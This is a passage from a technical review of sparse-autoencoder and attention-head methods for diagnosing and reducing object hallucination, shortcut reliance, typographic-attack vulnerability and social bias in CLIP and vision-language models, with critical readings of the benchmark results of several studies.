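Several simpler tests could help check whether prior knowledge produced the answer. If it did, the model should also say "yes" without the map, and it should say "no" more often when the question names a country that nobody associates with the Amazon. Ablating the features with the highest attribution on the word "Bolivia" should also weaken the answer. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but their steering experiment tested a possible remedy rather than the proposed cause.

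### One feature against invented objects

A single picture can't show how often a cause occurs, so several groups have looked for features that matter across thousands of pictures. Most of this work aims to reduce object hallucination, in which a VLM claims that an object is in the picture when it isn't. The groups usually measure hallucination with two benchmarks based on photographs from the COCO dataset.

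CHAIR compares the objects in a model's captions with those that people have labelled in the photographs. It reports the percentage of captions that contain at least one invented object and the percentage of all mentioned objects that are invented. POPE uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" In its hardest version, the questions about absent objects name things that often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

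Park, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *SAVE*, began with 10,000 questions like POPE's, half of them about objects that were present. GPT-3.5 had supplied the absent objects by listing things likely to appear in each scene. They divided the model's answers into correct and wrong, then calculated for each SAE feature how often it was active in each group:

$$s_j=f_j^{\text{correct}}-f_j^{\text{wrong}}$$

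A feature that is active in 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones scores 0.5. Park and colleagues call the feature with the highest score the visual understanding feature and the one with the lowest score the hallucinated feature. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the visual understanding feature's direction to its activations, using the same feature for every picture.

Hua, He and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation*, use nearly the same score but apply it to captions. They asked LLaVA-NeXT-8B to describe 4,000 photographs and recorded its activations at layer 25 whenever it named an object. This gave 1,784 examples, half with real objects and half with invented ones. Using the feature most typical of real objects and the one most typical of invented objects, they classified 73% of the held-out examples correctly,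 compared with 50% for guessing. Their method, SSL, adds the direction of the real-object feature to the image tokens and subtracts the direction of the invented-object feature from the words the model has already written.

Both methods reduced invented objects in captions:

| Study | Model | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of mentioned objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 31.2% → 21.4% | 7.9% → 5.4% |
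| Park and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 34.2% → 28.0% | 9.0% → 7.0% |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | 40.0% → 20.2% | 7.2% → 5.9% |
| Hua and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 29.6% → 25.2% | 8.0% → 6.5% |
| Hua and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.4% → 41.1% | 14.2% → 12.0% |
| Hua and colleagues | InstructBLIP-7B | 45.4% → 38.5% | 13.1% → 11.5% |

These figures are only comparable within a study. The two groups reported baselines of 34.2% and 29.6% for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, although both tested it on 500 COCO photographs. That difference is about as large as the improvement from SSL.

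For Qwen2-VL, steering halved the share of captions with an invented object, but it reduced the share of mentioned objects that were invented by less than a fifth. The most likely reason is that the steered captions mention fewer objects, so each has fewer chances to include an invented one. For the two LLaVA models in Park and colleagues' study, both measures fell by similar proportions, so mentioning fewer objects probably doesn't explain those results.

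### Whether the chosen feature is the cause

Park and colleagues' controls show that the choice of feature matters. Steering five random features left the percentage of LLaVA-1.6's captions with an invented object almost unchanged, at 31.0% on average, while strengthening the hallucinated feature raised it to 38.0%. In one example, the unsteered caption mentioned only one person with a hot dog, but strengthening that feature produced a description of people around a table and a possible social gathering.

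When Park and colleagues steered against the hallucinated feature, the percentage only fell from 31.2% to 29.8%. It should have fallen much further if that feature caused the ordinary errors. Most of the improvement from steering comes from adding a feature typical of correct answers, which can offset the errors without revealing what produced them. Adding the three highest-scoring features together gave 30.2%, far worse than the best one alone. Park and colleagues suggest that the other features add noise. Adding three directions at the same strength may also be too large a change.

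The visual understanding feature may simply detect large, clear objects. In the pictures that activate it most, it responds mainly to regions with objects, while the hallucinated feature often responds to the background. Questions about large, clear objects are easier, so a feature that detects them would be more common in correct answers even if it were unrelated to how thoroughly the model processes a picture.

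If steering improved a model's perception, it should also improve the model's answers to direct questions about objects, which POPE tests. LLaVA-1.6's accuracy rose from 92.2% to 92.6% on the easiest version of POPE and from 85.9% to 86.4% on the hardest, or about 13 more correct answers out of 3,000 on each. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the hardest version fell from 86.7% to 85.2%. Captions changed much more, which suggests that steering mainly affects which objects the model mentions. Steering didn't just bias answers toward "no", since about as many of LLaVA-NeXT-8B's answers changed from "no" to "yes" as from "yes" to "no".

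Park and colleagues propose a different mechanism. For one landscape picture, the unsteered model's probability for the word "boat" rose sharply just before the last layer. With steering, the rise disappeared and "mountain" became the most likely word. Steering also increased attention from the answer to the image tokens and reduced attention to the question. They concluded that the model relied more on visual evidence, which is possible, but more attention to the picture doesn't guarantee better use of it.

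Comparing layers also doesn't show whether steering affects how the model uses the image or only the text it writes. Steering LLaVA-1.6 worked about equally well at layers 12 and 24, where 21.6% and 21.4% of captions contained an invented object, compared with 29.0% at layer 20. Rajaram and colleagues found that image tokens mattered little in this model after about layer 12. At layer 24, the feature therefore probably acts on the text the model is writing, while at layer 12 it could still affect how the model uses the image.

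Hua and colleagues found SSL's two directions at layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT-8B but used them at layer 16 of that model, layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5 and layer 8 of InstructBLIP. This is another problem, because the same direction could represent an invented object in one model and something unrelated in another. Reversing the steering did increase hallucinations in all three models, which is hard to explain as a general disturbance. But although Hua and colleagues used random features as a baseline for classifying words, they did not compare the steering with random directions of the same length.

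The length matters because SSL makes large changes. It scales the added direction to each token's activation $x$:

$$x'=x\pm\gamma\,\|x\|\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.6, the setting for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, the added vector is 60% as long as the activation. At 1.5, only 2.6% of captions contained an invented object, but the captions were a third of their usual length. InstructBLIP broke down differently at 0.6. Only 0.8% of its captions contained an invented object, the best result on CHAIR's first measure, but 22% of the objects it mentioned were invented, and the captions were almost four times as long as before. It must have written long texts that named hardly any objects.

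Even at the recommended settings, steering that reduced invented objects didn't always improve the answers. GPT-4o rated the models' answers to 60 varied questions on a scale from 1 to 10. For LLaVA-NeXT-8B, SSL raised accuracy from 6.3 to 6.4 but reduced detail from 6.0 to 5.3. For LLaVA-1.5, it lowered accuracy from 5.3 to 4.7. The test is small, but its results fit the explanation that the steered model often avoids mistakes by claiming less.

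### Noise as a guide to unreliable features

SAVE and SSL steer inside the language model. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder for the cause of hallucinations. Lyu and colleagues trained an SAE with about 65,000 features and recorded the 20 most active on each picture. Ten features, which they call always-on, were in the top 20 for every picture and responded to general textures or areas of colour. The rest, which they call image-specific, varied with the picture's content, such as cats or grass.

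They then set each group to zero and measured the accuracy on POPE:

| Features set to zero | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 85.0% |
| Always-on | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Image-specific | 63.1% | 57.4% |
| Random, outside the top 20 | 84.3% | 84.7% |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that image-specific features are the main drivers of hallucination. The table doesn't quite support this, because removing these features mostly made the model miss objects that were present. It missed about 50% of them, compared with 13% before, while its false claims about absent objects rose from about 18% to 24%. The two scores are enough to work out both error rates, because POPE has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects. The F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. The random features were also a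 weak comparison, because they were less active to begin with.

A second experiment added increasing amounts of noise to the pictures. With more noise, the model hallucinated more and the set of active image-specific features changed more, while the always-on features stayed largely the same. Noise caused both changes, but the errors on clear photographs may have a different cause. One example is again an omission, in which noise weakened the features for a camera and the description became vaguer until it no longer mentioned the camera.

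Tests on two individual pictures give more direct evidence about causes. In one, LLaVA-1.5 answered that a black apple was red, and a feature for red strawberries was strongly active. Suppressing that feature changed the answer to "black", as did strengthening the apple features. These results point to a misleading cue in the encoder rather than the more obvious explanation, prior knowledge about apples. If the idea of an apple had suggested "red", strengthening the apple features would probably not have corrected the answer. In the other picture, which showed sheep, a dog feature was active and the model claimed to see a dog. Suppressing the feature corrected the answer. A picture with a real dog would show whether the feature responds to dogs in general or to something that only resembles one.

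The method that Lyu and colleagues built from these findings, Contrastive Neuron Steering, doesn't search for such cues individually. It runs the encoder on the original picture $v$ and on a noisy copy $v'$, compares the feature strengths $z$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde z=z(v)+\lambda\,\big(z(v)-z(v')\big)$$

The always-on features keep their original strengths. In a made-up example, a sheep feature has a strength of 3 on the clear picture and 1 on the noisy one, while a dog feature has 0.5 and 0.8. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the sheep feature rises to 4 and the dog feature falls to 0.35.

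The method helps if noise weakens the correct features and strengthens the misleading ones. But if noise had reduced the dog feature to 0.1, it would have raised the feature from 0.5 to 0.7 and made the error more likely. Lyu and colleagues report fewer hallucinations on several benchmarks. This can show that sensitivity to noise is a useful guide on average, but explaining why the model reported a dog among the sheep still requires examining the dog feature.

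### A direction without a feature

*REVIS* addresses hallucination without SAE features. It starts from the idea that visual information and text representations become mixed in the deeper layers, where the text can suppress what came from the picture. To separate them, it uses orthogonal projection, which removes from one vector whatever points in the direction of another. For a visual vector $v$ and a text vector $t$, the general formula is:

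$$v_{\perp}=v-\frac{v\cdot t}{t\cdot t}\,t$$

If $v$ is (3, 4) and $t$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The method adds this visual direction back into the model only at the depth where a calibration step indicates the suppression occurs. The word "sparse" in the paper's full title refers to this limited intervention.

A poor SAE can't make this approach miss a concept, but the direction represents visual information in general and has no top images that might reveal a narrower meaning. If restoring the direction helps at one depth but not at others, that is evidence of where the model loses visual information. It doesn't identify which object or association caused a particular mistake. A developer could then search the SAE features at that depth for the cause.

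### Questions that the picture can't answer

Sometimes a model should not answer a question, such as one about the colour of a car in a picture without cars. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that are active when LLaVA-1.6-7B declines such questions. They built multiple-choice questions with "Unanswerable" as one of the four options. Of these, 5,000 were answerable and 20,000 were unanswerable for one of four reasons: the question belonged to a different picture, asked about an absent object, contained a false assumption, or lacked the right answer among its options.

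They kept only the questions that the model handled correctly. They then compared each feature's average strength when the model declined with its strength when it answered, and chose the three features most typical of each. At layer 24, the best single feature separated the two groups almost perfectly. Steering adds the sum of the three declining directions, $v_A$, and subtracts the sum of the answering directions, $v_C$. A gate $g$ controls the strength for each question:

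$$g(x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x)-\tau}{T}\right),\qquad h'=h+g(x)\,\alpha\,(v_A-v_C)$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $u(x)$ is the average strength of the declining features at the end of the prompt. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The threshold $\tau$ lies halfway between the typical values of $u$ for the two groups, and $T$ is a quarter of the distance between them. Steering therefore has 88% of its full strength on a typical question the model would decline and 12% on a typical question it would answer.

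Hasanov and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. UNK-VQA mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and its main score is the harmonic mean of a model's scores on the two kinds, which is low if the model does badly on either. MM-UPD pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, and a model gets credit only if it handles both correctly.

| Method | UNK-VQA: answerable | UNK-VQA: unanswerable | Harmonic mean | MM-UPD: correct option missing | MM-UPD: options don't fit the question | MM-UPD: question doesn't fit the picture |
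|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| Instruction to decline if unsure | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Rejecting answers with a low probability | 31.1 | 44.8 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 48.4 | 54.7 |
| Steering without an SAE | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 | 25.9 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |

On UNK-VQA, Dr. No declines more of the unanswerable questions, by 17 points, but scores 6 points lower on the answerable ones. Its harmonic mean of the two scores is the highest, but only half a point above steering without an SAE. The comparison is reasonably fair because Hasanov and colleagues chose each method's settings on separate validation data.

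On MM-UPD, Dr. No does best when the question doesn't fit the picture, but rejecting improbable answers works much better when the correct option is missing. Hasanov and colleagues write that in all three parts of MM-UPD their method improves on instructing the model to decline, but according to their figures, it does so in only one.

The result for missing options was weak even though the researchers built 5,000 questions of this kind. They suggest that the model can still work out a plausible answer from the picture, so the task is closer to checking a list of options than to judging the picture. The selection of examples may have made the result worse. If the unsteered model rarely chose "Unanswerable" when the correct option was missing, few of those questions would have remained for finding features. The gate also steers hardest when the features for declining to answer are already active,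 so it does least when the model is about to answer with complete confidence.

If a single internal signal for missing evidence controlled whether the model declined, strengthening it should have helped about equally in all three parts of MM-UPD. The uneven results make it seem more likely that the model detects a mismatch between question and picture differently from a missing option. The higher scores don't explain why the model answered any particular question. It may have imagined the missing car or guessed its colour from the street, and more frequent refusals would hide both mistakes.

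### Robot policies

Similar errors occur in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce a robot's movements. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies state hallucination, which roughly means acting as if the scene were in a different state from the real one. The researchers applied SAEs to such models and compared clean successes, failures with a hallucination, and failures without one. One feature was weak during clean successes but strongly active around the hallucinations, with similar patterns across tasks and scenes. Including failures without hallucination is useful because a feature that appears in every kind of failure may only indicate that the robot is in an unusual position. A feature that becomes active before the wrong movement could be a cause, but one that becomes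 active afterward may be a response to the resulting situation.

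## Diagnosing reliance on written words and backgrounds

When a VLM reports a dog among sheep, nobody knows the true cause, so the diagnosis can't be checked. Datasets with a labelled shortcut solve this problem. A shortcut is a cue that usually predicts the right answer without defining it, such as water behind a waterbird. These datasets label each picture for both the class and the cue. Suppressing the features for the cue should raise accuracy on the pictures where the cue is misleading. The test shows whether the SAE has isolated the cue and whether the cue affects the answer, but it can't reveal an unsuspected cause.

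CLIP takes shortcuts because its training rewards any information that helps match a picture to its caption. The caption of a book cover often repeats the title, so reading the title helps CLIP match the two. A pond makes "duck" a better guess than "sparrow", even if the caption never mentions the pond.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra et al., 2026) measured how much backgrounds matter to CLIP. It used UrbanCars, a dataset in which each type of vehicle tends to appear with a certain background and a certain other object. Two pictures of the same type of vehicle on the same background had an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the type of vehicle lowered it to 0.584, so the background mattered almost as much as the type of vehicle. The background would probably matter less, relative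 to the subject, if the subjects looked less alike, such as a car and a bird.

### Blond hair and landscapes

Joseph and colleagues tried to remove two such shortcuts from CLIP. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, CLIP had to classify faces as male or female, and the misleading cue was blond hair. In Waterbirds, it had to tell waterbirds from land birds in artificial pictures that combine a photograph of a bird with a land or water background. They ablated the features that they had selected by contrast, one layer at a time. The relaxed rule, which tolerates some losses in other groups, gave much larger gains than the strict one:

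| Dataset | Suppression | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | None | 92.78% | 77.78% |
| CelebA | Strict rule, layer 7 | 93.61% | 81.11% |
| CelebA | Relaxed rule, layer 9 | 94.72% | 86.67% |
| Waterbirds | None | 68.81% | 22.43% |
| Waterbirds | Strict rule, layer 2 | 68.99% | 24.61% |
| Waterbirds | Relaxed rule, layer 5 | 70.07% | 36.60% |

The paper's main results list 71.95% overall accuracy for layer 2 on Waterbirds, but the appendix shows that this figure comes from a different SAE. With that SAE, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.65%.

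Some of these gains amount to only a few pictures. The CelebA percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 faces, which would mean six more correct answers under the strict rule and 16 more under the relaxed one. The Waterbirds percentages are consistent with a group of 642 pictures, which would mean 14 more correct answers under the strict rule and 91 more under the relaxed one. These results are also the best from up to five SAEs at each of 12 layers, so luck may have inflated them.

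The CelebA result is still more than luck. Under the strict rule, suppressing the blond-hair features didn't lower worst-group accuracy in any of the 58 combinations of layer and SAE, while suppressing random features left it at 77.78% every time. Random features are a weak baseline, but the consistency across layers makes it likely that blond hair influences CLIP's answer. Joseph and colleagues also applied the procedure to CLIP's own neurons. Worst-group accuracy then reached at most 80.56% on CelebA, under the relaxed rule, and didn't change at any layer on Waterbirds.

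### Why the background was hard to remove

Guessing between two classes would score about 50%. CLIP scored 22.43% on the worst Waterbirds group, so something systematically pushes it towards the wrong answer, and it still scored below 50% after the most successful suppression. The background may not be the only cause. If CLIP favours one of the two labels for birds in general, some errors would remain even without any background. Joseph and colleagues report only overall and worst-group accuracy, so their results can't separate the two effects.

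Part of the difficulty could be that features for water also help CLIP recognise waterbirds. Under the strict rule, the results for layers 6, 7, 8, 10 and 11 matched the unmodified model's to the second decimal place, most likely because no useful set of features passed the rule and so nothing was suppressed. An SAE trained on Waterbirds pictures didn't help either. It changed nothing at any layer under the strict rule and reached 30.22% at best under the relaxed one, so the problem wasn't simply that the other SAEs had seen too few suitable pictures.

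Removing a cue can also leave the model relying on a related one. Mertia and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars with PRISM, a method that takes descriptions of shortcuts and removes the corresponding information from CLIP's embeddings. A simple classifier trained on unmodified embeddings scored 38.71% on the worst group. After PRISM removed shortcuts proposed by a language model, the same kind of classifier scored 3.23%. Even when the researchers supplied the correct shortcuts, it scored only 17.74%.

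The two shortcuts appear to overlap inside CLIP, where the directions for the background and the extra object had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing one direction therefore leaves part of the other, and the classifier can shift its reliance to what remains. The removal may also take away information about the vehicle. PRISM derives its directions from text, so SAE features might separate the cues better, but if they don't, that would explain the weak results on Waterbirds.

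The results under the relaxed rule give some support to Joseph and colleagues' idea that diffuse cues are easier to isolate in early layers. The best layer for blond hair was between 7 and 9 with all five SAEs, while for backgrounds it was 1, 5 or 6, depending on the SAE. However, Joseph and colleagues compared only one local cue with one diffuse cue, in different datasets and with different classes. A comparison within the same photographs would be more convincing.

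### Suppressing written words

To defend CLIP against typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues suppressed the 495 features that they had selected for written words, about 1% of those in its last layer. This reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 percentage points. They then tested it on three sets of attacked pictures, alongside an earlier defence called Defense-Prefix:

| Defence | RTA-100 (1,000 pictures) | PAINT (110) | Disentangling (171) |
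|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Suppressed features | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Joseph and colleagues claim state-of-the-art performance, but suppression alone beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, by about one picture. It was slightly worse on RTA-100 and clearly worse on Disentangling. Using both defences together matched or beat Defense-Prefix on all three sets, so the claim is fair for the combination. The diagnosis doesn't depend on this ranking. The 25-point rise in accuracy on Disentangling, without any change to CLIP's weights, is good evidence that the suppressed features carried much of the written word's influence.

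Defense-Prefix changes the captions instead. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, trained a single artificial word that goes before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". CLIP matches a picture of a dog with "mouse" written on its tag to "a photo of a mouse". The added word is meant to make that picture less similar to "a photo of a [DP] mouse", while a picture of a real mouse still matches the caption.

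They trained the vector for this word on 100 ImageNet classes and kept CLIP itself fixed. For each picture, they made a copy with a wrong class name written on it. The training minimises:

$$L=L_{\text{defence}}+3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The first term is large when CLIP misclassifies the attacked copy, and the second is large when the artificial word changes CLIP's predictions for the original picture. On three sets of photographs with real attacks, average accuracy rose from 46.82% to 64.52%. Average accuracy on ten ordinary datasets fell by 0.64 points.

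Defense-Prefix is effective and takes little compute, but it doesn't show how CLIP processes written words. It also works only when CLIP compares a picture with captions. LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, so changing the captions can't protect it. Joseph and colleagues' intervention wouldn't protect it in its present form either, because they edited the last layer and LLaVA takes its image tokens from the layer before. Suppressing word features in an earlier layer might help, but they didn't test this.

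### Attention heads that read words

SAE features show what information a layer contains, but not how it got there. To trace written words through CLIP, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote a wrong class name on each picture in *Dyslexify*. At every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token alone, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word.

The object classifier improved gradually from layer to layer. In CLIP models of every size tested, the word classifier did badly in the first half of the model, then improved abruptly and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer. In the smallest model, the abrupt improvement began just after a few attention heads that put unusually high weight on the part of the picture with the writing.

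To check that these heads caused the errors, Hufe and colleagues changed how much the class token takes in from the image patches. If $a_p$ is its attention to patch $p$, the new weights are:

$$a'_{\text{class}}=\alpha,\qquad a'_p=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_p}{\sum_q a_q}$$

At $\alpha=1$, the class token receives nothing from the patches through these heads. Raising $\alpha$ made the attacks less effective and lowering it made them more effective, which is strong evidence that the heads carry the written word to the class token. As a defence, the researchers switched off such heads one by one as long as accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within one point of the original. This defence switched off at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

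Close attention to a word doesn't show what a head passes on, however. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, therefore trained a separate set of features for each head in the last fifth of CLIP's layers. Pictures that activate a text feature often have nothing in common except writing, so their average similarity to one another is low. Liu and colleagues call this average the Clarity Score and suppress the heads with unusually low scores, setting $\alpha$ to 1. They also tried a text-attribution score, which uses gradients to measure how far a head's features depend on patches with text. Averaged over five CLIP models, the accuracies were:

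| Defence | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The largest reported gain, 46.9 points, came from one model on the Disentangling set, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. Gains elsewhere were mostly much smaller. On ordinary pictures, the average loss was within the 1% limit stated in the abstract, but the largest model lost 3.3 points with the Clarity Score. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong for the picture reduced that loss to 0.4 points but somewhat weakened the defence.

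Liu and colleagues compared the heads they chose with 20 random sets of the same size. Some random sets also raised accuracy under attack considerably, by 16.5 points in one case. The chosen heads beat the best random set in every model, but by only 0.2 points in the largest.

Liu and colleagues did not compare their method directly with Joseph and colleagues' feature suppression, because the code was unavailable. They suggest that feature steering without an analysis of attention heads can do only about as well as Defense-Prefix. The evidence for this is weak, because Joseph and colleagues used a small CLIP model and the head method's advantage appears mainly in large ones. On the smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested, the Clarity Score method and Defense-Prefix were nearly equal, scoring 66.1% against 65.6% on RTA-100, 86.2% against 84.4% on Disentangling, and 67.3% against 68.0%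 on PAINT.

### Features or heads

Liu and colleagues argue that the individual head is the right unit for explaining typographic attacks. Their main evidence comes from comparing separate features for each head with one set shared by all the heads in a layer. They ranked the heads using each approach, then checked how well each ranking predicted the effect of suppressing individual heads.

With the text-attribution score, the shared features did about as well as the separate ones, and a gradient calculation that used no learned features did better than both. Only the Clarity Score clearly needed separate features. In one model, its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.712 with separate features and 0.494 with shared ones. The separate features are therefore useful for finding heads without labels or artificial text. But every version of the experiment suppressed whole heads,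 so it can't show that a fault lies in the heads and not in the features.

The two descriptions are compatible, because a head can carry information about a written word from the patches to the class token, and a feature can represent that information once it has arrived. Suppressing either one would interrupt the same process. Heads seem to be a better target for a broad defence, because a small number of them handle many different words. Explaining why CLIP predicted "mouse" and not "piggy bank" requires features that distinguish between the words.

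"Word-reading" may also be too specific a name for some of these heads. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads stayed almost the same in their smallest model. When they used blank borders instead of text, the resulting ranking predicted the effects nearly as well. Some of that model's heads may therefore respond to anything at the edge of a picture.

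The results for VLMs are much weaker. Liu and colleagues suppressed similar heads in the vision encoders of three VLM families and asked the models multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text. Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL improved slightly, but InternVL3.5 did not. Compared with suppressing random heads, suppressing the chosen heads made a difference only on the hardest questions. Perhaps these models spread the information over more heads, or the language model reads the text directly from the image patches.

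Models often should read the words in an image, for example when someone asks what a street sign says. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how much of this ability their defence removes. Hufe and colleagues recommend their defence for uses where manipulation is a greater risk than the loss of text recognition.

### Tracing a shortcut to the training data

Shortcuts usually begin in the training data, where SAE features can help find them. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) used features from CLIP to examine datasets of labelled pictures. It found that about 75% of ImageNet's pictures of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater. A model trained on them could learn to use sand as evidence of a turtle.

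ConceptScope runs the pictures of each class through an SAE and sorts the features into three kinds. Target concepts, such as the turtle's shell, are necessary for recognising the class. Context concepts accompany it without defining it. Bias concepts are context concepts that are unusually strong in the class. To separate target from context, Choi and Lim mask the part of the picture where a feature is active, then do the reverse and keep only that part. For concept $c$ and class $y$, they average two ratios over the pictures $x$ of the class:

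$$N=\operatorname{mean}_x\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y\mid x\ \text{without}\ c)},\qquad S=\operatorname{mean}_x\frac{P(y\mid x\ \text{with only}\ c)}{P(y\mid x)}$$

$P$ is CLIP's similarity between the picture and the class name. $N$ measures how necessary the concept is, $S$ measures how sufficient it is, and the final score is their average.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a turtle on a beach has a similarity of 0.30 to "sea turtle". Masking the shell lowers the similarity to 0.20, and keeping only the shell gives 0.27, so $N$ is 1.5, $S$ is 0.9 and the score is 1.2. If masking the beach changes nothing and keeping only the beach gives 0.18, the beach scores 0.8. The shell is a target concept if its score is far enough above the average for the class. The beach is a bias concept if its average strength in turtle pictures is at least one standard deviation above that of the other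 context concepts.

This method uses CLIP to determine which concepts are necessary, so if CLIP relies heavily on beaches to recognise turtles, the method could count the beach as a target concept and miss the bias. The strength threshold also compares concepts only within one class, so a concept that is common in every class could be counted as a bias. Checking how often a suspected bias appears in other classes could help catch this error.

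Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on datasets with known shortcuts by retrieving the ten pictures most strongly associated with each shortcut. On Waterbirds and CelebA, all ten were correct, but two older methods did equally well. On NICO++, a harder test, ConceptScope scored 73% to 74%, while the best older method scored 60% to 67%. In ImageNet and a dataset of scenes, ConceptScope also found links that nobody had labelled, such as those between necklaces and mannequins and between ice rinks and New York City.

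A link in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it. Choi and Lim looked for an effect on the accuracy of 34 models trained on ImageNet. They grouped test pictures by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than average for the class. Accuracy was highest when both were strong, lower when only the bias concept was weak, lower still when only the target was weak, and lowest when both were weak. This fits reliance on shortcuts, but a turtle away from the beach may also be harder to see. Putting the same turtle on different backgrounds would separate the two explanations.

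Mertia and colleagues found another way to locate suspicious training pictures, without an SAE. They looked for pairs of pictures from different classes that CLIP represents as very similar. Of 16 million pairs from different classes in UrbanCars, 986 exceeded their similarity threshold. Of these 986, 94.8% shared at least one of the two shortcuts, compared with 18.1% of all pairs. Someone could look through the similar pairs to see what they have in common, without guessing the shortcut first.

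### When to repair the data

If the developer can retrain the model and the imbalance is easy to correct, repairing the data is usually the better response. Adding pictures of turtles underwater helps the model learn what a turtle looks like, whereas suppressing a beach feature only removes one source of error. Repairing the data also preserves the model's ability to recognise beaches, which other tasks may need. The weak results on Waterbirds are another reason to prefer it when the cue is a background. ConceptScope can show where a repair might be needed, but Choi and Lim didn't retrain a model on corrected data to test how well the repair would work.

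Suppression makes more sense when retraining is impractical, as it is for most users of CLIP, or when the problem isn't an imbalance in the training data. Captions often repeat the words in a picture because those words describe it, and removing all such examples would leave a model that can't read. If a system only has to recognise objects, suppressing the model's response to written words at run time is simpler.

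Repairing a dataset like UrbanCars by balancing the backgrounds could lead the model to rely more on the accompanying objects. The developer should therefore test the retrained model on pictures that change one cue at a time, including cues the repair didn't target.

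## Tracing and measuring social bias

A shortcut becomes a social bias when the misleading cue is a person's apparent gender, age or race. Researchers could check answers about birds and cars against labels. But nobody can tell from a photograph whether a stranger is trustworthy, so tests of social bias often compare how a model treats different groups. The measures used in these comparisons have weaknesses that affect how much can be concluded from a steering result.

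### Fairness measures

The demographic parity ratio compares how often a model gives a certain answer for each group. If $\hat y=1$ stands for that answer and $g$ for the group, the ratio is:

$$\mathrm{DPR}=\frac{\min_g P(\hat y=1\mid g)}{\max_g P(\hat y=1\mid g)}$$

If a model labels 40% of the men and 50% of the women in a set of portraits as friendly, the ratio of the two rates is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means that the model applies the label to every group at the same rate.

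Equal rates are the right standard only if the groups don't differ in what the question asks about. Sasse and colleagues asked several models whether the celebrities in CelebA were wearing heavy makeup. Two versions of CLIP had ratios of 0.53 and 0.62, while three versions of LLaVA had ratios of 0.04 or less, which they call a troubling loss of fairness. But LLaVA was also much better at recognising makeup, and women in celebrity photographs presumably wear it far more often than men, so a perfect model would also have a low ratio. A high ratio can be misleading too. When the largest LLaVA had to state the gender of people in portraits it wasn't shown, its ratio was a perfect 1.00, apparently because it gave the same answer every time.

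Resolution bias belongs to VisoGender, a set of about 700 pictures of people at work. The model chooses between captions that differ in a pronoun, such as "the doctor and his patient" or "the doctor and her patient". For each occupation $o$, the score is the model's accuracy on women minus its accuracy on men, and the overall score is the average over all occupations:

$$\mathrm{RB}=\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o\in O}\left(\mathrm{acc}_o^{\text{women}}-\mathrm{acc}_o^{\text{men}}\right)$$

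This average can hide a stereotype. If a model does better on male surgeons by 0.8 and on female nurses by 0.8, the differences cancel out. The overall score mainly measures whether the model prefers one pronoun regardless of the job. It also doesn't measure accuracy. With misleading prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash got every question in one part of VisoGender wrong, so its resolution bias was 0.

The sign of the score is also doubtful. Sasse and colleagues say that a positive score means the model does better on women, but Gemini chose the female option about 95% of the time on the ordinary questions and scored −0.92. They may have subtracted in the opposite order. The size of the score is therefore more reliable than its sign, but their conclusion that models default to men under misleading prompts depends on the sign.

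### Running a benchmark without its images

To see which benchmarks really depend on the picture, Sasse and colleagues ran several of them with and without the images.

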